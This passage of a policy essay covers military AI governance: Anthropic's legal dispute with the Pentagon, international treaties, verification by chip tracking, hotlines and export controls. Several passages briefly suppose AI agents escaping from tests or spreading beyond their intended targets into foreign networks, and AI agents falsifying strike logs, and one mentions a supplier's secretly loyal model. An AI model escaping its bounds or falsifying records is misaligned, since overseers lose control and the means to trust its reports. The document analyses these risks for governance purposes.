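Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in April the Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital AI during a war, and sided with the government (MeriTalk quotes the decision).

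In June, NSPM-11 directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the policy. Waivers can last up to a year, and Breaking Defense notes that they could allow the NSA to use Mythos.

After Anthropic won in California in August, the government told the Washington court that the decision was irrelevant because it concerned a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). In September, a majority of the Washington court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that the company had asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November,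 according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that a company shouldn't decide how a democracy fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If they can forbid the use of Claude in autonomous weapons, another company could refuse to help defend an ally it dislikes. An army also can't plan around a tool that its maker might alter in the middle of a battle. Lawfare called Hegseth's actions legally weak but said the Pentagon had a real concern about whether Claude's supply was reliable.

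Anthropic's best argument is that a company doesn't have to build whatever a government asks for. Its lawyer told the judges in May that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it. *Anthropic Slams Hegseth's Security Risk Label At DC Circ* (Berg, 2026) reports that the company also calls the security risk label retaliation for its refusal. If the government may punish a supplier for disagreeing, other contractors will learn not to voice disagreement.

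These arguments are more compatible than they appear in the lawsuits. A company that declines a job isn't necessarily claiming a veto over the war, and the government can choose another supplier without ruining the first. The Pentagon may also have good reason to keep a tool it distrusts out of its contractors' weapons, but that wouldn't justify punishing the company for its opinions. The California court therefore seems right about retaliation, whatever the Washington court decides about supply.

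The democratic argument would be more convincing if Congress had decided what the military may do. For autonomous weapons, much of what counts as "any lawful use" depends on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite, so in practice Anthropic was asked to defer to its customer's own rules.

### How much a supplier can stop

Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI. Claude was part of Maven during the war on Iran, and by June Maven was also using Grok. Similarly, after thousands of Google employees protested in 2018 against the company's work on Maven, Google let the contract expire, and Palantir later took over much of the work. A company's managers can also drop its limits whenever they choose, as Google's did in 2025 with its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

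Suppliers also struggle to see what their customers do. Microsoft's own review found no evidence that its technology was harming people in Gaza. The Guardian then reported in 2025 that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon. Companies in China are even less free to refuse, because the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

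Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers, so that one company's secretly loyal model can't control every weapon. Trump also wants several suppliers, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. Buying from several protects against a treacherous supplier, but it also makes it easier to replace one that refuses a request on principle. If every leading company refused together, the government would find that much harder to get around, but their refusal would also be much closer to the private veto it fears.

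Forethought suggests organising AI researchers instead, through individual pledges not to work on certain uses of AI. These researchers have more bargaining power than most employees because companies compete fiercely for them. That power will shrink if AI takes over their work.

Anthropic's refusal probably had more effect on Congress than on the Pentagon. Forethought credits the dispute with drawing legislators' attention to autonomous weapons and surveillance. Senators had drafted rules on both within about three months of the label.

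## Restraints between countries: norms, treaties and verification

American and Chinese officials each justify moving fast on military AI by pointing to the other country. A domestic law can't remove that justification, because it binds only one side. An agreement between countries could, but almost everything governments have agreed to so far is voluntary.

| Arrangement | Date | Support | Binding? | Main gap |
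|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms | 2015 | All UN members | No | Nobody rules on whether a state broke them |
| UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity | Set up December 2025 | All UN members | No | Any state can block a decision |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | New mandate November 2026 | 128 parties | Undecided | No text due until 2028 |
| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023 | 47 states by November 2023 | No | China and Russia stayed out |
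| REAIM summits on military AI | 2023, 2024, 2026 | Over 50 states, over 60, then 45 | No | Neither the US nor China signed in 2026 |
| Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools | February 2024, code April 2025 | Over 20 states for the code | No | Leaves out tools that agencies build themselves |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | US and China | No | No definition of human control |

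### Hacking

The eleven UN norms include promises by countries not to let hackers operate from their territory and not to damage critical infrastructure, such as power grids. But the infrastructure norm covers only activity that breaks international law and "intentionally damages" the target. If an army's AI agent spread to a hospital that nobody had targeted, the army could claim that it hadn't broken the norm. The norm therefore covers misuse much better than accidents.

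The Global Mechanism, the forum that continues this work, held its first substantive session in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. Any state could block an applicant without giving a reason. Delegates discussed AI, which the previous UN working group had no mandate to address. Several described it as a force multiplier for hackers, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

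In July, Russia repeated its demand for a binding treaty on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). The United States and many European countries prefer to work out how existing law applies. They worried that a special group on international law would become a place to propose a treaty, and negotiators dropped the group from the plan, according to Global Partners Digital (2025). Western governments have long suspected that Russia wants a treaty that would also justify censorship, and they have reason to doubt the offer from a country they blame for NotPetya.

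Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process to deal with companies that sell spyware and other hacking tools. Its code recommends that governments regulate those companies and buy from them responsibly. States at the July session again complained about the spread of such tools. AI may make the code less relevant, because an agency that can get hacking help from a general-purpose model has less need for a spyware company.

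### Autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026. Instead, a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years and decide later whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the conference works by consensus, so the United States and Russia could block the majority. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons.

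Russia therefore wants a treaty on hacking but not on weapons, and the United States wants neither.

In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, described the outcome of the talks as a glass half full or half empty. "Half empty" seems closer, because the new mandate leaves the main dispute unresolved. Even a treaty might miss some of the most dangerous uses of AI. The UN defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which excludes Maven.

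The voluntary texts cover more than the binding ones. The Political Declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for a ["responsible human chain of command and control"](#) for military AI.

Japan's Foreign Ministry has published the text, which also requires military AI to comply with the laws of war. Vergun, in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023.

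The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. The 2026 summit's document, REAIM (2026), is the only one of these texts that deals directly with systems like Maven. It recommends that AI "support, not replace" human judgement, and that armies keep records detailed enough to investigate mistakes. But the summits have lost their most powerful supporters. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that China and the United States both endorsed the first document, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Of the 85 states at the 2026 summit, 40 had signed by late February, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The summit ended without a plan for another.

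A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* says China objected to vague principles that could lock in the West's technological lead, while the United States wanted to keep its freedom of action. The explanation of China's position is more useful evidence than the explanation of the American one, since a Chinese analyst has reason to think badly of American motives.

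### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). The promise was easy to make, because no leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. It also doesn't cover the systems that warn of an attack. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles and a president has ten minutes to respond, the president still makes the decision, but based on false information.

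The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have made similar promises, but have not agreed on definitions and aren't discussing how to enforce the promises. The Trump administration repeated the American promise in May 2026. Yet RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state voted against a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear risk or abstained.

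Trump and Xi apparently went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is an American official's account of a conversation, and neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A hacking campaign might not count as a major operation. If approving a list of targets counts as involvement, the strike on Minab would have met the standard.

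### What the law already forbids

Existing international law already makes most AI attacks illegal. The UN Charter forbids force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, whether the attacker uses a missile or software. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of how international law applies to cyberwar, concluded that the Stuxnet cyberattack had been a use of force. In war, armies must aim only at military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, such as checking whether a building is a school.

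The law is much less clear about hacking that breaks nothing. France says a cyberattack on its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain has said no specific rule of this kind applies to hacking. Only 37 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace (Khotcholava, 2026, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*).

International restraints mostly don't cover spying, because no treaty bans it in peacetime. Countries punish foreign spies under their own laws while sending spies abroad themselves. GTG-1002's thefts were therefore crimes in the victims' countries, but it is much harder to show that they broke international law. Governments have a legitimate reason to leave this gap open, since arms control relies on spy satellites.

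Propaganda usually falls outside international law's ban on intervening in another state's affairs, because the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the intervention must involve coercion. Changing another country's vote count would probably be coercive, but persuading its voters with lies usually isn't, because they remain free to vote as they like. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban propaganda for war, but the United States entered a reservation to protect free speech.

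The same treaty protects privacy, so a government that reads its critics' messages without a proper legal basis may break it. China has signed the treaty but never ratified it. Mali has ratified it, but its intelligence service still bought a platform with no warrant check.

### Why software is harder to inspect

New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count missiles because a missile is large, takes years to replace and can't be in two places. An AI model is a file, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere.

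Human control is even harder to verify. A drone that waits for permission to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could switch from one to the other with a software update an hour after inspectors leave. Cyber weapons add a further problem, because showing one to a rival's inspectors reveals the flaw it exploits, and the rival can then make the weapon useless by fixing that flaw.

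Frontier training is the main exception, since it needs vast numbers of specialised chips that few factories can make. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check whether their snapshots matched the training runs the owner had declared.

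Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 300 chips have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000. If the secret run needs only 100 chips, their chance falls to 26%. They can't find a run in a building they don't know about, so somebody would also have to track chips from the factory onwards.

Chip tracking might work to verify a limit on training ever more capable models. It would do little about hacking with existing models, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Breaking into AISI's hardest test network with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, and a register of data centres would not reveal an agency doing the same. Chip tracking therefore helps more against accidents with future systems than against most government misuse.

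### Inspectors and hotlines

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more than a chip register shows, but they might also steal the model. Countries have reason to fear this, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own eavesdropping. Two countries could instead build a sealed computer together that examines the training records and reports only whether they comply with the agreement. Each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it, and nobody has shown that such a system would work at the scale of a frontier data centre.

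Sealed records could also help after a disputed attack. An army would store the log of each AI-assisted strike and give its rival a short code calculated from the log. If the two later agreed to investigate a strike, the army would show the log to its rival, which would recalculate the code. The codes wouldn't match if anyone had changed a word. A matching code would prove only that the log hadn't changed since the army shared the code. If the army or its AI agents had falsified the log before then, the code would still match.

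Countries need much less trust to set up a hotline. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical but don't define an incident. If an American AI agent escaped into a Chinese power company's systems, American officials could call quickly to explain what had happened and how to stop it.

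A hotline call to explain an AI accident helps only if the other government answers and believes the explanation. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. A government could use the line to pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. The caller could make the explanation more believable by giving the victim technical details that help to remove the agent, but this would also expose the tool.

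### Narrow bans

Governments might accept a ban on hacking a few kinds of target, but they wouldn't accept a ban on all military AI, which would be impossible to verify. Hospitals are a good candidate for protection because attacking them has little military value and the damage is hard to hide. The laws of war already protect them, so the useful addition would be a clear peacetime rule that also covers careless damage. To comply, a government would have to stop its AI agents from spreading unsupervised, which would also prevent some accidents.

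Nuclear command systems are a more urgent and more difficult case. If Chinese engineers found an American agent in the network that carries launch orders, they couldn't easily tell whether it was there to listen or to disable their missiles. In a crisis, they might advise launching while they still could. Both countries would be safer if neither broke in, but a ban would be hard to maintain. A break-in would probably stay secret, the victim might not want to admit it, and each side would badly want to know what the other was planning. Even a partly effective ban would be worth having, since fewer intrusions would mean fewer chances for a fatal misunderstanding.

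### The test ban and the germ weapons ban

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered two or three. Neither superpower tested a nuclear weapon above ground again, although France and China, which hadn't signed, did so for years.

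The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposed a broad ban but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. The programme was easy to hide because laboratories that make vaccines can also grow germs for weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The leak was an accident, but it happened because the government was running a weapons programme that the treaty banned.

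Most limits on AI would be hard to verify for the same reasons as limits on germ weapons. The technology has many peaceful uses, a secret project can look like an ordinary one, and a cheating government may be the only one that knows about its own accidents. Very large training runs are easier to detect, as atmospheric nuclear tests were, because they need power stations and buildings that satellites can photograph, though the photographs don't show what the computers are doing. The 1963 test ban negotiators succeeded partly because they left out the tests they couldn't verify. A similar agreement on AI would limit huge data centres and attacks with visible effects, and leave out ordinary spying and most battlefield software.

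The test ban also required little sacrifice from its members, since they could continue testing underground. This made the ban easier to keep, but the ban did almost nothing to slow the arms race.

### Export controls

A government can try to deny the technology to a rival that won't agree to a limit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy with a licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

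The controls have probably slowed China, but they haven't kept it from having dangerous AI. Bessent said in the same interview that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks. Smuggling also weakens the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

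China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases. China's commerce ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The draft could stop a company from installing a restricted model in a foreign ministry's data centre, but foreign hackers could still use the model online or download an older open-source one. The draft would do more to protect China's technology than to keep dangerous abilities from other governments.

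Neither country's controls restrain its own government. Their effect on accidents is uncertain, because caution in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues equals the lead divided by the enmity. If controls raise the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity stays at 0.5, caution rises from 0.4 to 0.6, but if they also raise enmity to 0.75, caution stays at 0.4.

Controls can also make verification harder. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was many years behind. But if it succeeds, nobody outside China will be able to track those chips from the factory.

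### Whether rivals would cheat

Governments considering limits on military AI face a "prisoner's dilemma", a phrase quoted in Reuters' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Both sides might be safer if both held back, but each fears being the only one that does. People who expect cheating can point to the Soviet germ programme. A closer example is the 2015 agreement between Xi and Barack Obama that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own industry. The security company FireEye found that break-ins by Chinese groups had fallen sharply by 2016, but the fall had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

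Even detection doesn't guarantee a penalty. Hackers linked to China broke into American telephone networks in a campaign called Salt Typhoon, which may have exposed data from nearly every American's phone. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that the Trump administration paused plans for sanctions in December 2025 because officials feared they would jeopardize a trade deal.

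An agreement can hold without making cheating impossible if both sides would lose by its collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country gains 10 points by cheating if nobody notices, but loses 30 if its rival finds out and abandons the limit too. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 25%. If the country cares less about the limit and would lose only 5 points, cheating is worthwhile up to a 67% chance of detection. So an agreement that serves both sides can survive with fairly weak inspections, while one that mainly serves the stronger side needs very good ones.

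Hostile states have kept agreements to prevent accidents. In 1972, after years of dangerous manoeuvres between their warships, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules for avoiding collisions and required regular meetings at which officers reviewed each side's complaints, but it didn't limit how many ships either navy had. The agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the 1980s because neither navy wanted to start a war by accident.

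A similar agreement could require each government to warn the other within hours if one of its AI agents spread beyond its intended target. Armies might accept this requirement for agents that escape from tests or defensive work. Intelligence agencies would find it much harder to accept, because a warning would reveal that they had been inside the other country's networks.
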